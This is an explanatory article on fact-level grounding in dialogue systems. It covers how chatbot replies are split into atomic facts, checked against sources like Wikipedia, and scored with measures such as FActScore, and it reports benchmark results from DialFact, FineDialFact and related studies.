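# Fact-level grounding as a way to reduce hallucination in dialogue systems

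## What does it mean to ground a reply fact by fact?

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that replies to people in conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. Likely sentences aren't always true, and chatbots sometimes state falsehoods, or things that nobody can trace to a source, as fluently as everything else. Researchers call this hallucination. Grounding means tying a reply to a source outside the model, such as Wikipedia, a database or a clinical guideline, to reduce hallucination. Fact-level grounding splits the reply into single factual statements, compares each with the source, and keeps, corrects or removes it based on the result.

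The scale at which a reply is checked matters because a single reply can mix true, false and uncheckable statements. In an early experiment, reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) gave several chatbots the opening of a conversation in which a user names the French footballer Thierry Henry as an all-time favourite and asks what the chatbot thinks. One chatbot, which could search a stored copy of Wikipedia, replied that it loved him too, that he "is the current manager of French club Monaco", and that he was born in 1977. The birth year is right, but the Monaco job had ended by the time the researchers wrote up the experiment, so that statement was false. An encyclopaedia cannot confirm or deny that the chatbot loves Henry.

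When a reply gives a person's correct birth year but the wrong job, labeling the whole reply a hallucination discards the correct year, and labeling it accurate lets the wrong job through. Neither label identifies which words need to change.

### One label or many

Response-level judgement gives one label to the whole reply, while fact-level judgement labels each statement. The two error rates differ more as replies get longer. If 5% of a chatbot's statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a reply of ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply of thirty statements has about a 79% chance. Response-level judgement would therefore make a chatbot that writes the longer replies look about twice as unreliable as one that writes the shorter ones, even though both get the same share of statements wrong.

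Replies often mix supported and unsupported content. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and two other systems write short biographies, and counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others, so even the sentence is too coarse a unit. They compare two biographies, one with 66.7% of its statements supported and one with 10%. A rule that demands full support gives both a zero. People also write mixed replies. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to judge 200 human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia passages. Of these replies, 42.3% contained both supported and unsupported content.

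A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because the choice of unit can even change which model looks better. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares GPT-5 models with two older ones, o3 and GPT-4o. In it, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's replies contained a major wrong claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Length may be part of the reason, since o3 also made more correct claims per reply (7.7 against 6.8). The differences are small and the reply-level figure leaves out minor errors, so these results are not enough to rank the two models.

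Response-level rates are still useful when someone acts on a whole reply. For a nurse reading a dosage, for example, one dangerous error can outweigh nine correct statements. A simple fact-level percentage treats every statement as equally important, which Min and colleagues list among their assumptions.

### Faithful, true, or both

Henry did manage Monaco when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, so the chatbot's statement matched its source but was still wrong. A statement is faithful if it agrees with its source and true if it agrees with the world, and it can be either one without the other.

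*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with the Olympics. In one, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. In the other, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. That answer was false by late 2024 but consistent with the model's training data.

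Researchers disagree about which of these counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, so they would call the Tokyo answer a factual error, not a hallucination. They criticise two widely cited surveys for counting factual errors as hallucinations. The underlying distinction comes from earlier work on automatic summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what the document contains, from extrinsic ones, which add something it does not contain. Such additions can be true, but over 90% of those in the study were wrong, so missing support was a good sign of falsehood in the summarisers of 2020. Models that know more about the world may well add more true information, which would make missing support a weaker sign.

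For conversation, Dziri and colleagues define hallucination strictly, as anything the supplied passage cannot verify, "even if it is true in the real world". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ because of the models or the definitions used.

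A system that checks replies usually cannot inspect the training data, and it has no access to the world except through some source. It therefore needs a broad definition of hallucination, one that covers any statement that is false or that the source does not support. Min and colleagues say openly that they check whether a source that users trust supports a statement, not whether the statement is true once and for all. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, likewise treat the quality of the source as a separate matter that needs its own measurement. A checked reply therefore inherits the errors of its source. With that old copy of Wikipedia, even a flawless checker would have passed the Monaco statement.

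### Atomic facts and verdicts

Fact-level methods split a reply into atomic facts, which Min and colleagues define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The Henry reply contains at least two: Thierry Henry manages Monaco, and Thierry Henry was born in 1977. Arguably, there is a third, that Monaco is a French club. How to divide a reply into facts is partly a matter of convention, and any percentage of supported facts depends on that division.

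For each atomic fact, the system looks up evidence, meaning the passages or data in the source that bear on it. A checker, usually another language model, compares the fact with the evidence and returns a verdict. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines the three usual verdicts for conversation: the evidence supports the statement, refutes it, or does not give enough information to do either. In the paper's example, one speaker has family in Ireland and asks whether the other has been there, and the evidence describes Ireland as an island in the North Atlantic. A reply that puts Ireland in the North Atlantic is supported, one that puts it in the North Pacific is refuted, and one that calls it the most popular tourist location in Europe gets "not enough information".

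A reply that the speaker hasn't been but wants to go gets the same verdict, although it contains nothing to check. The verdict therefore covers both possible inventions and harmless remarks, and it is common. *FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people label 1,000 atomic facts from chatbot and reference replies against Wikipedia and the conversation so far. The evidence supported 381 and refuted 97, and the other 522 were "not enough information". The paper's instructions to the checking models put opinions and questions in that class along with unsupported claims. Deleting everything unsupported would have removed 62% of the facts, many of them possibly harmless, while acting only on refuted facts would have kept every invention that the evidence didn't contradict.

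It can also be unclear whether a fact is supported or refuted. One chatbot said the Stade de France, the French national stadium, holds 80,000 people, while Wikipedia's figure was 80,698. The human label was "refuted". One checking model gave the same label with one prompt, but with another it classified the number as reasonable rounding.

### What conversation adds

Fact-checking began with sentences that make sense alone, but replies in conversation often depend on what was said before. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and then asks how old he was at the time. The system answers that he was 25 years old. To check this, a reader has to know who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. The checkable statement is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall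 Music* came out, and most of its content comes from earlier turns.

Once the statement is complete, Rashkin and colleagues ask whether an ordinary reader would agree that, "according to" the passage, the statement holds. The passage gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of release, so the reader still has to subtract one from the other. A checker given only the latest reply cannot complete the statement. It needs either the conversation or a rewritten fact that already contains what the conversation supplied.

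Another problem is that replies often include opinions and small talk, which don't need verifying. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, found that 33% of the otherwise appropriate replies from their chatbots contained nothing to verify. These included opinions, suggestions, questions and claims about the speaker, such as one chatbot's remark that it lived in the Arctic. Such content often appears in the same sentence as a factual claim. One reply professed a love of pecan pie and said, correctly, that people serve it with whipped cream. Several general fact-checking models returned "not enough information" for the whole reply because of the personal claim. Splitting the reply avoids this problem because the claim about whipped cream can be checked separately.

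Splitting a reply into facts does not always help, because it can be unclear whether a statement is a claim or an opinion. Annotators for DialFact disagreed on cases like "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", and their agreement on whether a reply was checkable was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Suppressing everything unsupported also harms conversation. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences made up about half of the hallucinations that Dziri and colleagues found in Wizard of Wikipedia. They also tested a model trained to stay close to its evidence, which hallucinated in 36.0% of replies, compared with 81.2% for a plain GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But they classed 42.0% of its replies as uncooperative, meaning that the evidence supported the reply but the reply didn't fit the conversation, mostly because the model copied large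 chunks of the passage.

### Where the facts come in

A dialogue system can use facts before or after it writes a reply, or during training, and it may combine these approaches. Before the model writes, retrieval-augmented generation uses the conversation to search the source and gives the model the retrieved passages together with the conversation. Once the reply is written, a checker can compare it with evidence and a model can rewrite what failed. Alternatively, the system can draft several replies and send the best-supported one. During training, developers can use the results of checks to decide which replies the model should learn from. Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, describe early work on retrieval, on choosing among several drafts, and on training with well-grounded replies that a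 model had picked out. They warn that choosing replies for factuality alone can favour ones that mostly repeat the document.

Retrieval was the first big success in reducing hallucination. Shuster and colleagues had researchers in their own laboratory judge 100 replies from each model. They found some hallucination in 68.2% of replies without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the design. However, the best system's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it received 25 passages instead of five.

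In the same year, Santhanam and colleagues found evidence that retrieving the right passage does not by itself prevent hallucination. They gave GPT-2 models of four sizes the sentence a human speaker had relied on. Depending on the model and the method used to choose its words, 3.2% to 22.2% of the checkable replies still added information found in neither that sentence nor the conversation. When an automatic retriever had to find the passage in Wikipedia, the range was 18.2% to 43.2%. These percentages are rough, because each is based on about fifty replies and the annotators agreed only weakly. Unsupported additions occur because retrieval gives the model evidence without restricting its reply to that evidence.

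Larger models did better in that experiment, and the problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. In 2023 Min and colleagues tested PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. It scored 71.5%, though it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. In a third of the 30 errors they examined, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the reply on a detail such as a name or date. For example, the chatbot gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, while Wikipedia gave 2020. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) chose difficult, specialised questions for *HalluHard*, and the best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of its claims. OpenAI put the share of wrong claims from gpt-5-thinking at 4.5% on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing.

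Remaining errors like these are a reason to check replies after generation. Santhanam and colleagues proposed using their consistency detector to choose among candidate replies or to provide feedback for improving the model. Other researchers corrected replies against knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked triples, and WikiChat later built fact checks into a complete chatbot.

Whether checking fact by fact is worthwhile depends on whether it reduces hallucination beyond what retrieval or a second look at the whole reply would achieve, and whether the gain holds outside the conversations on which researchers tested it. The second condition is easy to overlook because Wizard of Wikipedia, the biographies, DialFact and FineDialFact all use Wikipedia as their source and mostly cover topics that have a Wikipedia article.

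## How is a reply split and checked, and how accurate is the check?

A fact-level checker usually works in four steps. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake usually carries through to the verdict.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve references | The reply and the earlier turns | A reply that makes sense alone | Wrong or missing names, dates or topics |
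| Decompose | The completed reply | A list of atomic facts | Missing, repeated, vague or altered facts |
| Retrieve evidence | One atomic fact, often with the conversation | A few passages from the source | Passages about the wrong subject, or without the decisive detail |
| Give a verdict | The fact, its evidence and often the conversation | Supported, refuted or not enough information | An overlooked contradiction, or a match that rests on shared words |

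Some systems fill in missing context after splitting a reply into facts. In FineDialFact, Chen and colleagues instead leave pronouns in place and give the checker the conversation along with each fact.

In one conversation, the last step fails after the others have succeeded. A user asks about the Minnesota Vikings' first NFL draft, the annual event at which American football teams choose new players, and then asks to see "their draft in 1963". One atomic fact in the reply is that the 1963 draft was on November 28, 1962, but the retrieved passage gives the date as December 3. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, had this passage and still answered that there was no direct evidence either way. A system that corrects only refuted facts would have left the wrong date in the reply.

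### Finding the evidence

A reply such as "He also directed the sequel" contains no name to search for. In DialFact, a 2021 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, a search using only the reply found the Wikipedia page with the right evidence in 60.8% of cases. Adding the previous two turns to the search raised this to 75.0%. The benchmark contains 22,245 replies, each with one label. Crowd workers wrote about half of them, and programs produced the rest by negating human replies, swapping names in them, or having a chatbot write from irrelevant evidence.

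Retrieval errors made the check much less accurate. The researchers' own model gave the right verdict on 69.2% of test replies when people had selected the evidence, but on only 51.6% when it used the automatic search. Leaving the conversation out of this last stage made little difference. Accuracy fell slightly to 68.1% with the selected evidence and rose slightly to 52.4% with the retrieved evidence. In that experiment, earlier turns mainly helped to find the evidence.

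Those were small models by current standards, and newer work gives the conversation a larger role. *VISTA* (2025) introduced a method that checks multi-turn conversations claim by claim. Across four dialogue benchmarks and eight language models, the method outperformed both a language model acting as a judge and FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed for biographies. FActScore also splits replies, so splitting alone cannot explain the advantage over it. The researchers removed parts of their method and found that much of the gain came from giving both the splitting model and the checker the conversation and examples of conversational language.

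Models can also reach the wrong verdict when the evidence is good. Gupta and colleagues found that models tended to answer "supported" when a reply and its evidence shared many words. One reply said that biathlon combines two sports into the cross-country ski race. The evidence named cross-country skiing and rifle shooting, but three of the six models they compared accepted the reply. Another reply correctly said that the musician Dave Grohl belonged to the group Them Crooked Vultures, and added that it was not one of his best groups. Four of the six models labelled this reply refuted, apparently because of the negative opinion.

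### Good and bad splits

Developers usually split a reply by showing a language model a few examples and asking it to break the reply into short sentences. Chen and colleagues did this with a Llama model. Two annotators then rated 100 splits from HybriDialogue, a collection of conversations in which people look for information. They scored each split 1 (good), 0.5 (acceptable) or 0 (bad) for how accurately, completely and clearly it reflected the original. The average was 0.883, which means that between 12% and 23% of the ratings were below "good", depending on the mix of "acceptable" and "bad".

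The researchers rated one split good. The reply placed the Mistersky Gas Power Plant in the village of Misterskaya, in the Republic of Bashkortostan, Russia, and the model split this into three facts: the plant is in the village, the village is in the republic, and the republic is in Russia. Later steps check whether these facts are true. The researchers rated another split acceptable. It turned one sentence about Fred Schaus into two facts, that he served as the sports director and that he served as the sports director of the Los Angeles Lakers. The second fact contains the first, so a percentage of supported facts would count the same information twice.

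The bad split came from a reply about the BBC's regional channels. Two of the model's 13 items repeated each other, and eight were bare names such as "BBC One Wales". A checker can't support or refute a bare name, but it could check the reply's claim that BBC One has a Welsh version.

The annotators gave the same rating in 85% of cases, but some of that agreement was luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

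κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases where two people agree, and p_e is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the 100 splits it was 0.562, which implies chance agreement of about 66%. Chance agreement is this high because most splits were good, and two people who nearly always answer "good" will often agree by chance. Chen and colleagues call the result moderate agreement.

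People and models can also split the same sentence into different numbers of facts. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but made a mistake once a model had split it. They sorted the splitting errors in these cases into four kinds. A split can leave out context or logical links, make a fact vague, break the text into too many or redundant pieces, or change its meaning. The prompt influenced which errors occurred. FActScore's prompt for the smallest possible facts often produced too many pieces, while the VeriScore method's prompt for only verifiable facts tended to drop context.

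Some of these errors are easy to repair by having a model look for them and revise the split. When Hu and colleagues did this for ChatGPT answers about world knowledge, the balanced accuracy of checks based on FActScore's splits rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50%.

### How much context should a fact keep?

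The instruction to make facts as small as possible has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides easily into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Those statements are easy to support but give a reader almost no information about the original claim.

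Very small facts can also leave it unclear whom they are about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a generated passage about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker given only that claim, without the rest of the passage, can match it to evidence about a different Ann Jansson and wrongly accept it. Replacing "she" with the name doesn't help, because both women have the same name.

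Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts", which contain enough context to have one clear meaning and as little else as possible. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both conditions. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but the evidence would then have to confirm those details, and many documents about her won't mention them. They therefore prefer the unambiguous rewrite that the most evidence documents would support.

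They tested the idea on 726 claims from generated biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% with plain atomic facts and 74.7% with molecular ones. A simpler prompt for adding context did slightly better, at 76.2%. But in a sample of 25 claims, people judged that 56% of its rewrites contained more than necessary, compared with 24% for the molecular method. All the methods did poorly on unsupported claims, though molecular facts did best, raising accuracy from 22.4% to 38.8%.

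Adding context to a claim makes an error harder to locate. In one example, the original claim is that an album came out in 2018, and the rewrite identifies it as the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". If the source confirms the year but not that the album is a compilation, the whole claim fails, and the system cannot tell which part caused the failure. In a controlled test with invented evidence, this kind of excess context affected 1.7% of claims with one rewriting prompt and 9.6% with another. Even at the lower rate, a biography with dozens of facts may contain an affected claim.

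A sentence can be ambiguous even in the context of the conversation, and guessing its meaning can introduce a new error. Claimify, a method developed by Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research, handles this in three stages. A language model first removes content that nobody could verify. It then drops any sentence whose meaning readers would probably disagree about even with the context. Finally, it splits what remains and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

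On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original text, compared with 99.2% for VeriScore. But VeriScore captured only 56.1% of the verifiable information, while Claimify captured 87.6%. A method can therefore look very faithful because it extracts little. The number of claims also varied widely, from 7,420 with VeriScore to 27,717 with another method. GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the grading, although the researchers checked samples by hand and usually agreed with it.

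Metropolitansky and Larson suggest judging missing context by its effect on the check. Suppose John Smith expressed support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim that he "supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and lead to the wrong verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson compared each claim with a version that contained all the relevant context. For about a fifth of Claimify's claims, the missing context changed the verdict or left it resting on evidence that did not support the full claim. For the other methods, this share was about two percentage points higher with one search engine and one to two points higher with another.

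When the splitting model drops an ambiguous sentence, that part of the chatbot's reply goes unchecked, so the developer still has to decide whether the user should see it. The figures above do not reflect this drawback.

### Does splitting make the verdict more accurate?

One reason to split a claim is to keep its true parts from hiding a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can outweigh the contradiction of a third, so that the checker returns "supported". In its medical example, splitting isolated the decisive part, about the degeneration of certain nerve cells, and led to the right verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same mistake in cases where the splitting model did not split a statement with several parts.

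Across many claims, however, splitting does not consistently improve accuracy. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it hardly changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while making checking two to four times as slow and expensive. Hu and colleagues found that splitting tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's method raised one weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a much stronger checker's from 80.0% to 71.1%.

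They explain this as a trade-off between easier questions and more opportunities for error. In their model, the gain from splitting is

A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e_r)

A is the checker's accuracy at a given level of complexity, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the complexity of its pieces. The term e_r is the error from a single search, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and from all the searches for the pieces.

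An example with invented numbers shows how splitting can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose E is 15% and e_r is 5%. If a weak checker judges 60% of complex claims and 80% of simple ones correctly, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker judges 88% of complex claims and 92% of simple ones correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from about 84% to 78%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict its size.

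Their experiments with text length fit this account. Splitting single sentences into more pieces generally made results worse, while results for nine-sentence texts peaked at six pieces and then fell back to where they had started. A fixed rule for splitting is therefore unlikely to suit every reply. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) makes the same criticism for cases where the density of facts varies, and proposes learning how finely to split instead.

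Splitting claims about numbers has had mixed results. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a 31.6% improvement from splitting, but also errors from splitting too finely or too little. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made the verdicts worse. The researchers attribute this mainly to sub-questions about side issues, which drew the model's reasoning away from the central claim.

Matching evidence to each piece may matter more than the split itself. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the relevant evidence for each. Without the split, Qwen3-14B, an open model, judged the rumours with 60.7% balanced accuracy. When the model was given the smaller claims with matched evidence, accuracy was 65.6% if the claims had correct labels and 64.3% if the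 labels came from the model's own earlier predictions. When the full evidence was repeated after each claim instead, accuracy was 61.2% with correct labels and 44.1% with predicted ones. People matched the evidence in this experiment, but an automatic checker has to find its own.

Most of these experiments combine the separate verdicts into one judgement and test whether that judgement improves. A chatbot that edits its replies also has to locate the words to change, so splitting can be worth doing even when it leaves overall accuracy unchanged. If accuracy falls, however, the system will correct the wrong words more often.

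### How accurate are the verdicts on single facts?

FineDialFact tests verdicts on individual facts. Chen and colleagues took conversations from HybriDialogue and from OpenDialKG, which contains film and book recommendations and chat about sport and music. Several language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT models, wrote replies, which the researchers mixed with the original ones. Any errors in the generated replies arose naturally, because the researchers did not ask the models to make mistakes.

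For each fact, the system searched Wikipedia using the fact and the conversation together. Two annotators with no experience of language models picked out the relevant passages and chose a verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The first two chose the same verdict for 78.2% of the 500 HybriDialogue facts (kappa 0.615) and 78.8% of the 500 OpenDialKG facts (kappa 0.633). In HybriDialogue, the annotators marked 181 facts as supported, 55 as refuted and 264 as "not enough information". The figures for OpenDialKG were 200, 42 and 258.

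With labels this uneven, accuracy can mislead. A checker that always answered "not enough information" would be right about 52.8% of the HybriDialogue facts. F1 is harder to inflate in this way. It combines precision, the share of a checker's "refuted" verdicts that are correct, say, with recall, the share of truly refuted facts that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a checker labels 50 facts as refuted and 30 of those labels are correct, its precision is 30/50, or 0.60. If 55 facts are truly refuted, its recall is 30/55, or 0.55, and its F1 is 0.57. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, weighted equally. A checker that always answered "not enough information" would score only 0.23 on HybriDialogue.

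Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. In the plain prompt, they asked the model only for a verdict. In the second, they asked it to reason step by step, and in the third, they also supplied worked examples similar to the fact being checked.

| Model | HybriDialogue: plain | Step by step | Worked examples | OpenDialKG: plain | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
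| GPT-4o | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.835 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.688 | 0.680 | 0.730 | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.688 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.528 | 0.643 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.716 |

GPT-4o with worked examples had the best score on both collections, 0.750 and 0.862. Qwen3-32B, however, did worse with worked examples than with step-by-step reasoning alone. After training on 3,000 examples that GPT-4o had labelled and explained, the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.707 and 0.835, about the same as GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

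The averages don't show how often a checker misses false statements, which are the ones a chatbot most needs to correct. However, the recall for refuted facts can be worked out from the published accuracy, average recall and geometric mean of the recalls for the three verdicts. With worked examples, GPT-4o found 30 to 32 of the 55 refuted facts in HybriDialogue and 31 or 32 of the 42 in OpenDialKG. The best checker in the study therefore missed more than a third of the false statements across the two datasets. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on labels without explanations classified 79% of all HybriDialogue facts correctly but found only three of the 55 refuted ones.

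These recall figures are imprecise. With only 55 cases, chance alone could move GPT-4o's recall by about 13 percentage points in either direction. DialFact's test set has many more refuted examples (3,935 of 11,809 replies) because it includes replies that people wrote or programs generated to be false. It therefore gives a more precise measurement, but these errors may differ from the ones chatbots make on their own.

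Detection of false statements is also weak outside Wikipedia. Only 8.3% of the smaller claims in the Twitter rumours were false, and Akhter and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B caught 31.4% of the false ones in their test set. Only 27.6% of the claims it labelled false were false, so a system that rewrote every claim the model flagged would mostly have changed statements that the evidence did not contradict.

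Some apparent errors in FineDialFact may be reasonable disagreements. GPT-4o's best verdicts matched 80.4% of the final HybriDialogue labels, while the two annotators initially agreed on 78.2%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the final labels include a third annotator's decisions on disputed cases, but they suggest that a perfect score is not a realistic target. One disputable case is the statement that the television series *Primeval* revolves around a team of scientists. The evidence describes a professor and other characters who investigate time anomalies for the British government. The human label is "supported", but DeepSeek-R1, using step-by-step reasoning, answered "not enough information" because the cast also includes an administrator and a soldier.

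FineDialFact also does little to test retrieval, because its annotators chose evidence from passages that the search had already found. If the search missed the decisive page, the annotators could label a fact "not enough information", and a checker that gave the same label would be scored as correct. FineDialFact's scores therefore probably overstate how well the full procedure works on new replies. DialFact's annotators, in contrast, could search Wikipedia themselves when the evidence they saw was insufficient.

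Its models are also no longer current, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the newest models in the comparison date from 2025. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader idea of how newer models perform. Its test used errors that language models had planted in Wikipedia passages and question-and-answer material, partly because natural errors are rare and expensive to label. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% at telling altered texts from unaltered ones, while most of the other 13 models scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models were much worse at locating and correcting the errors. The models judged whole texts and received no evidence for each fact, so we can't tell from these results how they would do on FineDialFact. But the results make it unlikely that newer models can reliably find the wrong words in a fluent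 text.

### When is a rounded number wrong?

When a user asked which stadium has a high capacity, a chatbot replied that the Stade de France has 80,000 seats, while the source gives 80,698. Qwen3-32B reached opposite verdicts on this reply under two methods. When it reasoned step by step, it answered "refuted" on the grounds that the source gives a precise figure and the reply doesn't use a word like "around". The human annotators had also chosen "refuted". With worked examples in the prompt, the model answered "supported", treating 80,000 as a reasonable approximation.

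Chen and colleagues attribute the second verdict to excessive reasoning, which fits with Qwen3-32B scoring lower when given worked examples. But the reply is less than 1% off. 80,000 is a good answer for someone who wants to know which stadiums are large, though it would be wrong for someone allocating tickets. The researchers prompt the checker to answer "false" when the evidence directly contradicts a statement, and not to make inferences. Neither instruction specifies whether a rounded number counts as a contradiction.

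The right verdict in cases like this depends on how much precision the conversation needs, so better models alone won't resolve them. Developers can set a tolerance for numbers and give the same rule to the annotators and the checker. Without that rule, the same sentence can count as a hallucination under one prompt and a supported fact under another, and a system that acts on the verdict may rewrite a reply that was good enough for the user.

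## How is hallucination scored fact by fact?

After a checker has labelled every atomic fact, the score still depends heavily on which facts are counted in the total. Excluding facts that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts raises the score, and a paper could report the score with or without them as factual accuracy.

### FActScore and its total

Min and colleagues put every fact in the total. For a single reply,

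FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A model's score is the average over its replies, excluding those where it declined to answer. The measure was developed for biographies because they contain specific statements and few opinions, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well and rarely contradicts itself. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%.

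Annotators could also label a fact irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier statement that turned out to be unsupported. These facts stay in the total, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. Its score of 71.5% would be about 85% without the irrelevant facts, judging by the published averages.

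Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. The one using ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than one based on LLaMA, an open model, but its mistakes were mostly accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. It therefore gave ChatGPT's own biographies a score of 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers. The LLaMA checker gave them 58.7% because its errors in both directions largely cancelled out. An accurate average score therefore doesn't show that a checker judges individual facts well enough to correct a reply.

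FActScore is poorly suited to conversation for two reasons, according to *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025). First, it doesn't use the rest of the conversation, so a checker given only "She also stars in The Land of Girls" can't identify who "she" is. Second, it has no label for statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute, so it counts opinions as unsupported facts.

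### Two scores for dialogue

The same paper, which mainly presents methods for drawing on knowledge graphs, proposes two measures to replace FActScore in dialogue. If S, R and N are the numbers of supported, refuted and "not enough information" facts, then

Dialogue fact score = S / (S + R)

Unverifiable share = N / (S + R + N)

The researchers call the second measure NEIP, for "Not Enough Information Proportion", and treat lower values as better. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, gives the verdicts. It receives the atomic fact, the conversation and Wikipedia passages about the people and things mentioned, and is instructed not to use its own knowledge or make inferences.

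The instruction also lets the checker count the conversation itself as evidence. This is necessary for checking a reply that refers to something the user said about themselves. However, if a user makes a false claim and the chatbot repeats it, the checker can label the repetition as supported unless the passages it retrieved contradict it.

To test the verdicts, two people labelled 100 samples from HybriDialogue and 100 from OpenDialKG, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's verdict matched the final label 78% of the time on both datasets. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 on HybriDialogue and 0.67 on OpenDialKG. The two people had initially agreed with each other 76% to 81% of the time, so the model matched the final label about as often as they had agreed.

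That supports the verdicts reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence for small differences in the score. With 100 samples, the 78% could be off by about eight percentage points either way. The comparison also doesn't show whether the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes for every chatbot. If it accepts claims more readily when they are written in one chatbot's style, a gap of two or three points between two systems could come from the checker.

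### A worked example

Suppose a reply contains ten facts, of which four are supported, one is refuted and five are unverifiable. Its FActScore is 4/10 (40%), its dialogue fact score is 4/5 (80%), and its unverifiable share is 5/10 (50%). The table shows how changing the reply affects these scores.

| Reply | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | FActScore | Dialogue fact score | Unverifiable share |
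|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Refuted fact deleted | 4 | 0 | 5 | 44% | 100% | 56% |
| Refuted fact replaced with an uncheckable one | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
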